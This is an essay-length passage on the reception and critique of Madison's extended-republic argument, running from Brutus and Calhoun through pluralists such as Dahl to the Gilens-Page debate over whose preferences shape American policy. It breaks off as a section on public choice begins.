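Five weeks before *Federalist* No. 10 appeared, a New York opponent of the Constitution argued that the size of the country would protect its rulers from the people. He wrote as Brutus, and historians still dispute his identity. In *Brutus, no. 1*, dated 18 October 1787, he wrote that citizens trust rulers they know, can hold to account and can remove. He expected none of these conditions to hold in a republic the size of a continent. Most people would know very few of their rulers and little of what those rulers did. The people of Georgia and New Hampshire would not know one another's minds, and so "could not act in concert" to replace their representatives.

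The Constitution gave the first House of Representatives sixty-five seats. With the three million inhabitants Brutus counted, each member would represent about 46,000 people. Voters in Georgia could remove their own members, but changing the majority required voters in several other states to do the same, and Georgians had no easy way to learn whether those voters were angry too. Madison had hoped that large districts would select for merit, but the Federal Farmer, another pseudonymous opponent of the Constitution, thought that so few seats would go mostly to a "natural aristocracy" of wealthy and well-known men, and seldom to ordinary farmers and tradesmen.

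Brutus added that citizens who do not trust a government will not help its magistrates enforce the law. The government must then either remain weak or keep an army to enforce its laws, and he thought a government that relied on an army was the most dangerous kind. He also feared that in a large state a few men in high office would command the troops, collect the revenue and grant pardons, and that it would be "scarcely possible" to call them to account.

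Like Madison, Brutus thought the Union contained very different interests, but he counted this against it. He thought representatives from such different places would constantly contend with one another and get little done. Madison welcomed some of that contention because it would stop one interest from ruling. But a legislature too divided to act may also be unable to restrain the officers who command the troops, though Brutus did not make this connection.

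Six days after Brutus's essay, Madison conceded in a letter to Jefferson that citizens of too large a republic might find it too difficult to unite in their own defence. Both men accepted that size could have this effect, but they disagreed about whether the United States was already too large, and neither could measure it. The introduction to a teaching edition of Madison's *Federalist* No. 10 suggests that the essay may have been a response to Brutus, but No. 10 does not address this difficulty. Madison came closer to an answer in January 1788, in *Federalist* No. 46, where he predicted that the state governments would raise the alarm, correspond and organise resistance together. That is a reasonable reply, but like Montesquieu's confederate republic, it relies on organised member states with their own officers and militias, and hardly at all on the variety of interests among citizens.

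### How little the argument influenced ratification

Few of Madison's contemporaries took up the argument. The legal scholar Larry Kramer claims in *Madison's Audience* (1999) that it "played essentially no role" in the making of the Constitution (quoted in Wilson Quarterly's *Madison's Futile Argument*). By Kramer's account, only George Washington knew of the theory before the Convention. Madison presented it several times in the early weeks, but most delegates did not follow him, because he was a poor speaker and they thought of society as a few fixed orders. Other delegates' notes usually omitted or garbled the point. Madison lost every proposal he based on it, including the national veto over state laws, which Kramer considers the key to the scheme.

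Kramer adds that few people read No. 10 during ratification and that its dry style weakened its effect on those who did. Starting Points' *Madison and the Constitution* (2021) agrees that *The Federalist* did not circulate widely. Raphael's *The Federalist #10 and #51* (2013) calls it a myth that the two essays settled the case for the Constitution.

Kramer's finding weakens one common defence of the extended-republic argument, that the Constitution's long survival is a successful test of Madison's design. The argument could still be sound even if nobody listened to it, but the delegates designed the government for other reasons and left out the part Madison thought essential. They also dealt with the debtor majorities of the 1780s more directly, by forbidding the states to issue paper money or impair contracts. That prohibition protects creditors regardless of how many groups there are or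 what they want.

### Madison in opposition

Madison entered the new Congress as an ally of the government, but within about two years he was leading the opposition to its policies. Alexander Hamilton, his co-author on *The Federalist* and now secretary of the treasury, wanted a lasting national debt, a national bank and public support for manufactures. In *Madison v. Hamilton*, Sheehan (2004) connects their break to a disagreement about public opinion, which was closely tied to their conflicting readings of the Constitution and plans for the economy. Madison came to think Hamilton's policies were giving the government a faction of its own. In August 1791 he warned Jefferson that speculators in public debt would become a praetorian guard, bribed by the government and able to bully it.

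The chronology in Madison's *The Writings, vol. 6 (1790-1802)* dates his first essay for the *National Gazette* to 21 November 1791. Philip Freneau edited this opposition newspaper while working part-time as a translator under Jefferson, then secretary of state. Madison used the essays to reconsider how size affects a republic.

Madison wrote in *Public Opinion*, published in the *National Gazette* on 19 December, that the larger a country is, the harder it is to find out its real opinion and the easier it is to counterfeit it. He added that people respect an opinion more when they believe a great country holds it, which strengthens the government, and that each person in a great country feels less significant, which may endanger liberty. Suppose a farmer in Georgia dislikes a new tax but reads a false report that the rest of the Union approves of it. He cannot easily check, so he may keep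 quiet. His silence makes the report more believable to his neighbours, and officials can benefit from a majority that does not exist.

He proposed better communication as a remedy. He wrote that good roads, domestic trade, a free press, newspapers that reach everyone and representatives who travel back and forth are together "equivalent to a contraction of territorial limits" and favour liberty where a country is too large. In No. 10 he had counted the difficulty of communication as a protection against oppressive majorities, but four years later he wanted to reduce that difficulty because he now feared the government more than the majority.

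Madison made similar points in two other essays in the series. In the *National Gazette* of 3 December he urged citizens to root out local prejudices and "mistaken rivalships" and to unite the states' affairs in one harmonious interest, while guarding against encroachment by the national government. In *Government*, in the *National Gazette* of 2 January 1792, he wrote that a bad king need not fear "combinations against him", and that the danger from such a king grows with the size of his dominions. Brutus had made nearly the same complaint about the officers of a large republic.

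The essays do not contradict No. 10 outright. Madison had told Jefferson in 1787 that a republic could be too large, and in 1791 he proposed making a large one function like a smaller one. But he had changed his mind about where the danger lay. In "A Candid State of Parties", in September 1792, he divided the country into a republican party that trusted the people to govern themselves and a smaller anti-republican party that favoured the rich. He expected the smaller party to stay in power by stirring up local, political and occupational prejudices so that the larger could not unite. The variety of interests that No. 10 had treated as a protection for minorities could therefore help a minority in office rule the majority.

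Madison and Jefferson responded by building a national party, whose supporters called themselves Republicans. Its members in Congress voted together, its newspapers reprinted one another, and its local leaders agreed on candidates. This made it easier for people with a common aim to find one another and act, whereas the fourth condition of Madison's argument requires that to be difficult. A party organised to resist a government can also win power and use the same organisation to govern, as the Republicans did for many years after 1801. Their embargo on foreign trade and the War of 1812 drew bitter protests from New England, whose merchants and shipowners complained that they bore an unfair share of the cost.

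### The Sedition Act

The Federalists, as Hamilton's party called itself, controlled both houses of Congress and the presidency in 1798, during an undeclared naval war with France. They passed the Sedition Act, which made it a crime to publish false, scandalous and malicious writing against the government, Congress or the president. The penalty was up to two years in prison and a fine of up to $2,000. The act did not protect the vice-president, Jefferson. It expired on the last day of President John Adams's term, so it could not be used against the Federalists if they lost the next election.

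The House passed the bill 44 to 41. Prosecutors brought cases against more than a dozen people, most of them connected with Republican newspapers. They also convicted Matthew Lyon, a Republican congressman from Vermont, whose constituents re-elected him while he was in jail.

Neither the number of factions nor the separation of powers, Madison's two kinds of check, stopped the Sedition Act of 1798. Fear of France gave people in many places and trades the same motive, so the number of groups offered little protection. One party held both houses and the presidency, so nobody with a veto wished to use it, and Supreme Court justices presided over several of the trials. The act also restricted the press, which Madison had recommended in 1791 as the remedy for a country's excessive size. This made it more dangerous for opponents of the faction in office to learn how many others agreed with them.

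Madison secretly drafted the Virginia Resolutions of 1798 in protest, and Jefferson drafted a similar set for Kentucky. The plan in *Federalist* No. 46 called for other states to join, but none did, and several northern legislatures condemned the protest. But the Republican party won the presidency and Congress in the elections of 1800, when Jefferson beat Adams by 73 electoral votes to 65, and the act lapsed on schedule. So citizens of an extended republic could still combine against their rulers, though they needed a national party to do it and won narrowly.

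Slavery also added to Jefferson's margin. The Constitution counted three-fifths of a state's enslaved people in allotting House seats and electoral votes. Without the electors that the southern states gained this way, Adams would probably have won.

### Slavery as a division into two

Madison knew in 1787 that the country had fewer interests than No. 10 suggests. On 30 June he told the Convention that the real division of interests was between the northern and southern states, mainly because some had slaves and others did not. The delegates had been arguing for weeks that it was between large and small states.

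In the same speech he said that any interest in danger of attack should have a constitutional power to defend itself. He had considered basing one house of Congress on the free population alone and the other on the whole population, with slaves counted in full. This would have given the South the advantage in one house and the North in the other. He hesitated to press the plan because he did not want to encourage the division and because the two houses would not have equal powers. So when he faced two great blocs, Madison turned to a plan that would let each block the other. Five months later he published No. 10, which does not mention slavery.

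The Convention settled the matter by bargaining. Madison described one of the bargains in an 1819 letter printed in *The Writings, vol. 9 (1819-1836)*. Most states wanted to stop the import of slaves at once, but South Carolina and Georgia declared that their people would never accept a constitution that did so. The delegates agreed to prevent Congress from banning the trade for a number of years, then had to choose whether that period would end in 1800 or 1808. New Hampshire, Massachusetts and Connecticut voted for 1808, partly to reconcile the two southern states to a federal power over commerce and navigation, which New England wanted. South Carolina and Georgia also insisted on a clause that protected the arrangement from amendment.

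Groups with different interests had blocked, conceded and traded, as Madison expected in Federalist No. 10. But the people harmed by the eight extra years of slave imports had no part in the bargain. Enslaved people had no votes to offer one of the winners for joining a new coalition, so no northern faction lost an election by ignoring them.

Madison's extended republic did not protect enslaved people. Slavery was already law in the southern states, so it needed no new majority, and enslaved people could not vote. This was true even in South Carolina, where they made up about 57 per cent of the population in 1860 and would have been a majority under a general right to vote. The three-fifths rule even used their numbers to give slaveholders extra political power. Many southern states also made it a crime to teach slaves to read or to let them assemble freely, which made it harder for them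 to organize in their own defence.

The variety of northern interests did not help enslaved people much either. In June 1833 Madison assured the Kentucky senator Henry Clay that the South had little reason to fear northern interference with slavery. He wrote that northerners had an interest in a union with the slave states as merchants, shipowners and manufacturers. Many different groups thus had a reason to leave an injustice alone.

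When Madison presented his argument to the Convention on 6 June 1787, he himself used slavery as an example of what happens when a majority shares an interest. He said the "mere distinction of colour" had been the ground of the most oppressive dominion men had ever exercised over men. The example shows that he understood that enslaved people were victims of a faction, but his remedy did nothing for them, and he held slaves until he died.

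### Majority rule and nullification in 1833

Tariffs brought the sectional quarrel to a crisis. Many southerners believed that high duties on imports enriched northern manufacturers at the expense of southern planters. In 1828 Vice President John C. Calhoun of South Carolina anonymously drafted a protest claiming that each state had a right to suspend a federal law within its borders. Supporters called this nullification, and South Carolina tried it in 1832. Some defenders of nullification argued that majority government was the most oppressive kind, at least in a country as large and divided as the United States.

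Madison, by then in his eighties, opposed them. In his *Letter from James Madison to Daniel Webster* of March 1833, he praised the Massachusetts senator for a speech that "crushes" nullification. He gave a fuller answer the same year in a letter on majority governments, but Starting Points reports that he never sent it.

Madison repeated the old claim that majorities abuse their power less often in large communities than in small ones, and now said experience supported it. He thought the federal government had committed fewer and less obvious abuses than the states had before 1787. Kramer's view that Madison gave up his theory after ratification is therefore too strong. But Madison did not count the abuses or take slavery into account, and he was comparing the government he had helped to build with the ones he had set out to correct.

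Madison had a better argument against the claim that smaller units would be safer. The nullifiers said that the Union was divided but each state was united. Madison answered that Virginia was divided too. One district grew corn and cotton, another tobacco, and another wheat. Some places badly needed canals and roads and others did not. Eastern and western Virginia had split over questions connected with slavery as sharply as North and South ever had in Congress. He wrote that if a majority could not be trusted where interests conflict, it could not be trusted anywhere, and he asked how many parts Virginia would have to be split into before the people in each part all wanted the same things.

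Elsewhere in the letter, Madison predicted that every country would sooner or later divide into those who raise food and raw materials and those who make other goods, with one class or the other "a decided majority of the whole". He thus abandoned the second condition, that no group is near a majority, and argued instead that the alternatives to majority rule were worse. He argued that government by a minority would be no less biased, and that only an absolute ruler with an army could overpower every faction. He hoped that trade between the two classes would eventually soften their conflict.

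He also pointed out that canals, steamboats and railroads had brought distant parts of the Union closer together than remote parts of Virginia used to be. He meant this as proof that the country was not too large to govern, but he did not mention that an oppressive majority could travel and correspond by the same means.

Madison also conceded in the letter that a majority under the Constitution may be a minority of the people, since states and districts have unequal populations. He accepted that such a minority could oppress everyone else, but thought public opinion would usually restrain it unless the army was on its side. He had first raised the possibility of an armed minority in 1787, and he still had no remedy for it within the theory.

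### Calhoun's two parties and his veto

Calhoun gave the opposing argument its most complete form in *A Disquisition on Government*, which he finished shortly before he died in 1850 (Calhoun 1992). He argued that because people feel what affects them directly more strongly than what affects others, rulers will abuse power unless the ruled can resist them. In his view, elections make rulers answer to the majority but do not restrain the majority, whose members have the same failing.

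Calhoun thought that the many interests Madison had expected to obstruct one another would instead merge. If no interest had a majority, he argued, those most alike would combine, each conceding something, until together they formed a majority. He held that this would happen even "without preconcert or design", though it might take a long time, and that the community would then divide into "two great parties", one trying to keep control of the government and the other to gain it.

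Calhoun thought this would happen even if everyone had the same occupation and wealth, because groups would still compete to control a government that taxes everyone and spends the money on only some. To illustrate, suppose ten equal groups each pay 10 in tax and the government spends the whole 100 on six of them. Those six receive nearly 17 each, a net gain of almost 7, while the other four lose 10 each. The six therefore have a reason to stay together and raise the tax. Calhoun called the side that gains tax-consumers and the side that loses tax-payers.

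He thought size made the problem worse, because the larger and more varied the country, the harder it is to write laws that affect everyone equally, and the easier it is for one part to plunder another under laws that look fair. He did not think alternation in office would help much, because a majority that may soon lose power is more tempted to abuse it.

Calhoun had good evidence for part of this objection. Two national parties had formed within a few years of ratification, and Madison had helped to build one of them. But Calhoun thought bargaining would only delay a majority, and he assumed that the majority would hold together once formed. From the 1830s to the early 1850s, the Democrats and the Whigs, the two main parties, each had a northern and a southern wing, and neither could take a firm position on slavery without splitting. The North, the larger section, did not plunder the South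 through either party, but the same restraint meant that both parties left slavery where it was.

Calhoun's remedy was the *concurrent majority*, under which each major interest must consent to a law or can veto it. He argued that even a system that recognised only a few great interests would go far towards preventing plunder, since a coalition large enough to pass a law would leave too few people outside it to be worth plundering. He also predicted "kind feelings" throughout the community and a rivalry among its parts to promote one another's interests (quoted in Rice 1991, *John C. Calhoun*).

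Vetoes protect a minority that holds one, but they also make good laws harder to pass. With ten vetoes instead of three, a just law that each interest independently supports with probability 0.7 would pass less than 3 per cent of the time. Calhoun replied that people who must agree will find a way, as jurors do. He also pointed to Poland, where for some two centuries any member of the legislature could block its proceedings. But the Polish peasants had no veto, and Hume had used the same country as an example of nobles oppressing everyone else.

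This is also the main objection to Calhoun's scheme. Someone must decide which interests receive a veto. In his constitutional theory the veto belonged to the states, and Southern state governments answered to white voters. Infoplease's *Calhoun, John Caldwell* describes his work as an attempt to define democracy as protection for one minority, the South. In the Senate in 1837, he called slavery "a positive good." *John C. Calhoun* attributes to him the view that there are no natural rights and that liberty is a reward that rests on the subjection of others. If he held that view, he left slaves without a veto deliberately.

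Calhoun's motive does not refute his argument, and a minority with better claims could use the same reasoning. But the theory is flawed whoever uses it. Calhoun wrote that every individual could trust the majority of his own interest to speak for him against the others. This assumes that everyone within an interest wants the same thing, which Madison had denied about small republics in 1787 and about Virginia in 1833. A veto for South Carolina strengthened the state's rulers, and more than half the people there were slaves.

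The book appeared in 1851. *Calhoun versus Madison* argues that it strengthened the convictions of southern leaders in the decade before the Civil War and persuaded the English liberal Lord Acton that the Confederacy was defending minority rights. According to Infoplease, Calhoun's ideas appear in the Confederate constitution, which forbade any law impairing the right of property in slaves.

Madison had foreseen the sequence in an 1834 letter to Edward Coles, his former secretary. He feared that popular leaders with no hope of winning national office might unite the South by persuading Southerners that their interests could never be reconciled with the North's. Nullification would come first, then secession, and finally "a farewell separation".

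In 1860 Abraham Lincoln, who opposed the spread of slavery, won a majority of the electoral votes with about 40 per cent of the popular vote, almost none of it from the South. Alexander Stephens of Georgia, who later became vice-president of the Confederacy, told his state's legislators that Lincoln could do little harm because his opponents would still have majorities in both houses of Congress. For the moment, the slave states had much of the blocking power that Calhoun had wanted for them. Seven of them still left the Union before Lincoln took office, and four more followed after the fighting began. No. 10 had relied on regular votes to defeat a minority faction, but this faction had its own governments, raised its own army and was defeated only after four years of war.

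## Interest-group pluralism and its critics, from 1908

*Federalist* No. 10 attracted little attention in its first century. Alexis de Tocqueville referred to more than fifty of the *Federalist* essays in *Democracy in America*, his study of the United States in the 1830s, but never to No. 10. Adair, in *The Tenth Federalist Revisited* (1951), credits its later fame to the historian Charles Beard, who published *An Economic Interpretation of the Constitution of the United States* in 1913.

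Beard argued that the men who wrote the Constitution stood to gain from it as creditors, merchants and holders of public debt, and he searched Treasury records for their holdings. He called No. 10 "a masterly statement of the theory of economic determinism in politics". Madison did consider property the most common source of faction, but he listed others too, and he divided property owners into landed, manufacturing, mercantile and moneyed interests. Forrest McDonald reexamined the delegates' holdings in the 1950s and found that the delegates did not divide over the Constitution as Beard's account required.

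If politics is a contest between people with property and people without, every republic has the same two factions, and a larger territory only adds people to each. Beard's reading therefore rules out one of the conditions Madison's argument needs, which is that there are many groups and none is close to a majority.

Arthur Bentley, a Chicago journalist, proposed in *The Process of Government* (1908) to describe all politics as the pressure of groups on one another. He defined a group as a number of people acting in a common direction, and held that its interest did not exist apart from that activity. He denied that society as a whole had an interest, because he found groups on opposing sides of every question he looked at.

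Bentley's approach leaves no room for Madison's distinction between a faction and a harmless group. An observer who adopts this approach can study both without judging either, but has no basis for calling a law oppressive. Few political scientists used Bentley's book until David Truman revived it four decades later.

### Truman's two mechanisms

Truman published *The Governmental Process* in 1951, when trade associations, unions and farm organisations were well established in Washington. He treated such groups as a normal part of politics rather than a defect in it. He thought new groups formed in waves, when economic or technical change upset the relations between existing ones. For instance, large employers provoke workers into forming unions, and employers then form their own associations. His book became a founding text of *pluralism*, the view that competition among many organised groups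 keeps any one of them from ruling.

Truman thought overlapping membership would keep the strongest group from taking whatever it wants. Most people belong to several groups, and a measure that helps them as members of one may hurt them as members of another. Suppose a group with 55 per cent of the voters wants to tax church property, but a fifth of its members are devout churchgoers who refuse to support the tax. Its support falls to 44 per cent and the measure fails. Truman's mechanism can therefore break up an existing majority from inside, which Madison's variety of interests cannot do because it works only if no group has a majority to begin with.

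Many factions prevent tyranny only if their memberships cut across one another. In the 1840s the Methodists and the Baptists both split into northern and southern churches over slavery. A southern Baptist planter then had one fewer tie to people who disagreed with him, and by 1860 his region, church and economic interest all put him on the same side.

Truman's other mechanism was the potential group. People who share an interest but have not organised may do so if someone harms them badly enough, and politicians who expect this will avoid harming them. His potential groups included the many citizens who believe in fair procedure and civil liberties and would mobilise if an organised group broke those rules too openly.

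Truman's potential groups protect people only if the victims can combine fairly easily, which is again the problem of defensive concert. The threat of their organising may achieve little, as one of his own examples shows. Following the political scientist V. O. Key, he noted that the white planters of the Mississippi Delta had to speak for their Black neighbours on health and education, although those neighbours were barely organised and could not take part in politics. The planters chose what to ask for, and it fell far short of equal rights. Mancur Olson later gave a general reason why some large groups never organise.

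### Dahl's restatement of Madison

In 1956 the Yale political scientist Robert Dahl tried to turn Madison's reasoning into definitions and testable hypotheses in *A Preface to Democratic Theory*, now in print in an expanded edition (Dahl 2013). He warned that he had supplied some assumptions Madison left unstated, and that it was a little unfair to treat a working politician as a theorist. His reconstruction, slightly simplified, is as follows.

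1. An *external check* on a person is a reward or penalty, or the expectation of one, that comes from someone else.
2. *Tyranny* is any severe deprivation of a natural right.
3. Any individual or group without external checks will tyrannise over others. This holds for minorities and majorities alike.
4. The goal is a republic without tyranny.
5. Such a republic must meet at least two conditions. Nobody may hold all legislative, executive and judicial power at once, and factions must be unable to act against the rights of other citizens or the lasting interests of the community.

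Madison and his contemporaries supported the third step with examples from Greek and Roman history and the assumption that people pursue power as far as they can. These do not show that every unchecked group becomes a tyrant, but Madison needs only a strong tendency toward tyranny.

Dahl had more trouble with the definition of tyranny. In *Federalist* No. 47 Madison defined it as the accumulation of all powers in the same hands. Separating the powers then prevents tyranny by definition, so the claim that it does is not an empirical one. Dahl therefore redefined tyranny as the deprivation of natural rights. But Madison's generation agreed on those rights only in the abstract, and none of them gave a satisfactory account of how far a government may limit a right before becoming tyrannical.

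Dahl thought Madison's contemporaries would at least have counted any limit on a person's natural rights as tyranny if it was imposed without that person's consent. But if every citizen must consent, then any tax on an unwilling minority is tyranny, and no republic can avoid it. If the majority's consent is enough, the majority tyranny that Madison feared is impossible by definition.

*A Postscript to Professor Dahl's "Preface"* (Morgan 2013), an early reply by the philosopher Douglas Morgan first published in the 1950s, called this case against Madison procedural, and perhaps more peripheral than profound. People can recognise clear cases of tyranny, such as slavery, without a definition. But the lack of one matters more than Morgan allowed. People who disagree about whether debt relief was tyranny, for example, have no agreed way to settle it, and nobody can count acts of tyranny in large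 and small republics to test whether size reduces them.

Pluralists remember the book for its later claim that Madison had exaggerated the protection that comes from officials checking other officials and underestimated the protection that comes from a diverse society. Dahl doubted that the constitutional checks would work without social diversity, or that a country with such diversity needed all of them. He also thought that majorities seldom decide particular policies, in America or anywhere else, and that a democracy differs from a dictatorship in being governed by many minorities instead of one.

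This favours relying on many factions over relying on vetoes to check tyranny. Britain offers some support, since a parliamentary majority there faces few formal vetoes and has not been noticeably more tyrannical than an American one. The American South counts against it, because most Black southerners could not vote in 1956, even though the United States had as many organised groups as any country in the world. Dahl acknowledged this problem. He claimed only that active and legitimate groups could make themselves heard, and conceded that a group kept inactive by law or violence might have no opportunity to defend itself.

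Dahl called his alternative *polyarchy*, meaning rule by many. Krouse describes its starting point as three aims: popular sovereignty, political equality and majority rule. Dahl turned these into eight observable conditions, which no real country fully meets. *Robert Dahl, A Preface to Democratic Theory*, a handbook chapter on the book, describes it as ironic that polyarchy rests on Madison's own aim of preventing anyone from exercising arbitrary power. Dahl later concluded that two centuries of experience in other countries counted against Madison's claim about size.

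### New Haven

Dahl tested the pluralist picture in *Who Governs?* (1961), a study of New Haven, Connecticut, then a city of about 150,000 people. Earlier researchers had often asked well-informed residents who held power in their town, and the answers usually pointed to a small business elite. Dahl thought this method measured reputation for power. He used interviews and records to reconstruct the main decisions in urban redevelopment, public schools and party nominations. He then asked whose proposals had succeeded and whose objections had blocked a proposal.

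He found different leaders in each area, with little overlap apart from the mayor. Few of the city's leading business owners also belonged to its high society, and neither group ran the schools or the parties. Money, votes, time, popularity and official position were all useful, but no group had most of every one. Most citizens used only a fraction of the influence they could have had, so an injured group could use more. When a developer began to put up cheap metal houses in a working-class district in 1953, the residents acted as Truman had said a potential group would. They organised, stopped the developer and went back to their private lives.

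Dahl's study was careful, but it covered only New Haven over a short period, and redevelopment there looked worse a few years later. The programme displaced thousands of households, many of them Black, and the city had a riot in 1967. In the 1970s the sociologist G. William Domhoff re-examined the evidence, with access to Dahl's interviews, and concluded that local business leaders and Yale had shaped redevelopment much more than Dahl believed.

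### Who takes part, and over what

E. E. Schattschneider had attacked the pluralists on different grounds in *The Semisovereign People* (1960). He accepted that groups compete but thought most people had no place in the competition. In the pluralist heaven, he wrote, "the heavenly chorus sings with a strong upper-class accent". In an index of organisations that lobbied Congress between 1946 and 1949, he counted 825 business bodies out of 1,247. He guessed that about 90 per cent of Americans could not get into the pressure-group system.

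A count of organisations is a crude measure of influence, because businesses often fight one another, as railways fought truckers. Schattschneider's better point was that the side winning a private dispute wants to keep it private, while the losing side has a reason to draw in more people. An industry that wants a tariff does best if nobody else hears of it, because the majority cannot vote down a minority faction in a dispute it never learns about. Schattschneider thus denied that power follows votes and that combining is equally hard for everyone. He put his hopes in strong parties competing for a majority, which was closer to Madison's practice in the 1790s than to No. 10.

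Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz took this further in "Two Faces of Power" (1962), arguing that a group has power when it wins a public decision but also when it keeps a question from coming up for decision. They gave the example of a professor who means to object to a policy at a faculty meeting but says nothing because he expects to stand alone or be thought disloyal. A researcher who studied only the meeting's votes would find no conflict. They made the same complaint about Dahl's study of New Haven. Dahl had no test for whether his three areas were the important ones, they said, and the city's rich had little stake in two of them, since many lived in the suburbs and did not use the city's schools.

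If they are right, outvoting a faction gives no protection on questions it can keep off the agenda. Pluralists replied that anyone can imagine an issue that never arose and blame its absence on the powerful, so the claim may be impossible to test. Matthew Crenson tested it in *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971) by comparing two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana. East Chicago adopted a clean-air law in 1949, but Gary did not until 1962. East Chicago had several steel companies, while U.S. Steel had built Gary and dominated it. The company hardly needed to lobby, because local politicians expected it to object and left the matter alone. Gary also had a stronger party organisation, so the number of companies cannot explain the whole delay, and two towns are a small sample. But few other studies have compared a single dominant interest with several rivals on the same question.

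Charles Lindblom, Dahl's colleague and sometime co-author, gave a general account of such power in *Politics and Markets* (1977). Voters punish governments for unemployment, and firms decide whether to invest, so officials try to keep firms content even when no firm has asked for anything. A union or a church can threaten to campaign against a government, but a large employer can also build its next factory somewhere else. Lindblom's argument directly challenges the condition that power follows votes, and it does not depend on bribery, secrecy or an apathetic public. By 1977 Dahl had also accepted that business was not just one interest group among others.

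### Agencies and their clients

Theodore Lowi thought that the groups had stopped competing. In *The End of Liberalism* (1969), he argued that Congress now routinely passed vague laws and left the substance to agencies, which settled it with the organised interests they were supposed to regulate. His main example was farm policy, in which he described some ten separate systems for credit, soil conservation, price supports and so on, each with its own agency, committees of farmers and supporters in Congress.

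Many groups exist in such a system, but they rarely come into conflict. Cotton growers have no reason to check the dairy farmers if each group has its own programme and taxpayers fund both. Grant McConnell, who made a similar case in 1966, connected it to Madison's argument that a small constituency is easier for one interest to dominate. An agency that answers only to the people in one trade has a very small constituency, so by creating many such agencies the government had in effect created small republics inside the large one.

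Lowi's objection mainly challenges the condition that the government is not itself a faction, because he argued that each organised group controls part of it. He wanted Congress to write clear rules and the courts to strike down laws that delegated too much power. This would have returned some disputes to Congress, where many interests meet. He may have overstated how stable the groups' control was, since Congress deregulated airlines and trucking about ten years later against the wishes of most of the companies and unions in those industries.

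### Whose preferences policy follows

None of these writers could measure influence across the whole of national policy. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page tried to do so in "Testing Theories of American Politics" (2014). Gilens had collected 1,779 survey questions, asked between 1981 and 2002, on whether people favoured a specific change in national policy. For each change, he estimated support among people with median incomes and among the affluent, at the 90th percentile of income. He also recorded the positions of 43 powerful interest groups and whether the government made the change within four years.

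The table gives their estimates of how strongly adoption is associated with each kind of support. The middle column shows the estimates for each kind alone, and the last column shows the estimates when all three are considered together.

| Whose support | Taken alone | All three together |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| The affluent | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

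Gilens and Page found that average citizens seemed to influence policy, but that this estimated influence almost disappeared once they allowed for the preferences of the affluent and of interest groups. They concluded that average citizens had "little or no independent influence". When about one in five of the affluent favoured a change, the government adopted it about 18 per cent of the time, and when four in five did, about 45 per cent. They also found that business groups had more influence than groups with a mass membership. If Gilens and Page are right, the United States did not meet a condition of Madison's argument, that power follows votes.

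Bashir (2015) questioned the inference, arguing that the preferences of the middle and the affluent were too alike to separate. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017), in *When Do the Rich Win?*, re-examined the same policies and found that majorities of both groups wanted the same thing on 1,594 of the 1,779 questions. On the remaining 185, the affluent got their way 53 per cent of the time and the middle 47 per cent.

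Gilens and Page had anticipated part of this objection. Citizens who happen to agree with the affluent may get the policies they want without having any influence over them. That answer does not explain why middle-income citizens got their way nearly as often as the affluent when the two disagreed. But most proposals fail regardless of who supports them, so a group can often get its way merely by opposing change.

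The most thorough re-analysis, Enns (2026), *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, reports a correlation of 0.94 between the preferences of middle-income and affluent people. In his earlier work, Gilens tried to avoid such overlap by studying only policies on which two income groups differed by more than ten percentage points. Enns argues that this step created the result. A made-up example with four policies shows how.

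| Policy | Support among the poor | Support among the affluent | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 50% | 0.40 |
| B | 50% | 70% | 0.50 |
| C | 50% | 30% | 0.30 |
| D | 70% | 50% | 0.40 |

The poor like B more than A and D more than C, and in each pair the policy they like more is more likely to be adopted. But when the four policies are pooled, the poor appear to have no influence, because the average chance of adoption is 0.40 whether 30, 50 or 70 per cent of them are in favour. Statisticians call this *Simpson's paradox*, in which a pattern that holds within each part of the data vanishes when the parts are combined.

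Two explanations fit these numbers exactly. Officials may follow the affluent alone, with every ten points of affluent support adding 0.05 to the chance of adoption. Or they may give both groups equal weight, with every ten points of support from either group adding 0.025, while A and B get a further 0.10 for another reason, such as party leaders' support.

The real data show a similar pattern. On the 723 policies where rich and poor differed enough, Gilens's method estimates influence at 0.02 for the poor and 0.46 for the affluent. When Enns let policies that the affluent like more have a higher baseline chance of adoption, the estimates became 0.33 and 0.31. He also generated artificial data in which both groups had equal influence, and Gilens's method still found almost none for the poor. Applied to other divisions, the method suggests that policy does not respond to women, Democrats or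 independents either, which is hard to believe.

This does not show that the poor have influence. When Enns ran further simulations in which only one group had influence, his corrected method wrongly found influence in both. He concludes that these data cannot separate the influence of the income groups. The 2014 article used a different method, comparing the groups on all the policies at once, but he finds its results sensitive to an assumption about survey error that nobody can verify.

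Enns also compared the public with interest groups, and estimated 3.11 for the public, 2.37 for business groups and 1.11 for mass-membership groups. The gap between the public and business was too small to be statistically reliable. He takes these results as evidence that policy responds to ordinary people, which seems too strong. If the public and the affluent want nearly the same things, officials who listened only to the affluent would produce much the same figure for the public. The result for business groups is more convincing because their positions differ more from the public's.

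In *Is government policy actually "virtually unrelated to the desires…"* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman accepted Enns's statistical point but doubted that it changed the political conclusion much, since a policy is still more likely to pass when the affluent like it more than others do. Enns replied that this is different from responsiveness and may not even be an advantage for the affluent. In 1986, for example, only 17 per cent of them wanted to cut $700 million from Medicare, the health programme for the elderly. Even fewer of the poor did, so the cut was among the policies more likely to pass, though most of the affluent opposed it. Enns suspects that something else explains the pattern, perhaps organised interests, the very rich or the politicians' own views.

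Neither side has data on the very rich. A family at the 90th percentile had an income of just over $155,000 in 2022, which two California schoolteachers might earn together. A national survey of 1,500 people would include about fifteen from the richest 1 per cent and one or two from the richest 0.1 per cent, too few to analyse. Enns thinks the very rich probably do have undue influence, and Gelman agrees that influence must rise steeply towards the top of the income distribution. A commenter on Gelman's post suggested that the richest 1 per cent disagree among themselves, and that a proposal reaches the agenda only if some of them support it. Nobody has tested this, and a survey about proposals already on the agenda could not test it.

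## Public choice: how minorities win under majority rule, from 1959

While political scientists argued about how to measure the influence of organised groups, economists had a theory of why such groups should be expected to win. They founded *public choice*, which uses the tools of economics to study politics and treats voters, groups and officials as people pursuing their own ends. James Buchanan, who won the Nobel prize in economics for his part in it, traced the approach back to Madison's *Federalist* essays in a passage that the blogger DBx quotes in *Quotation of the Day* (2017).

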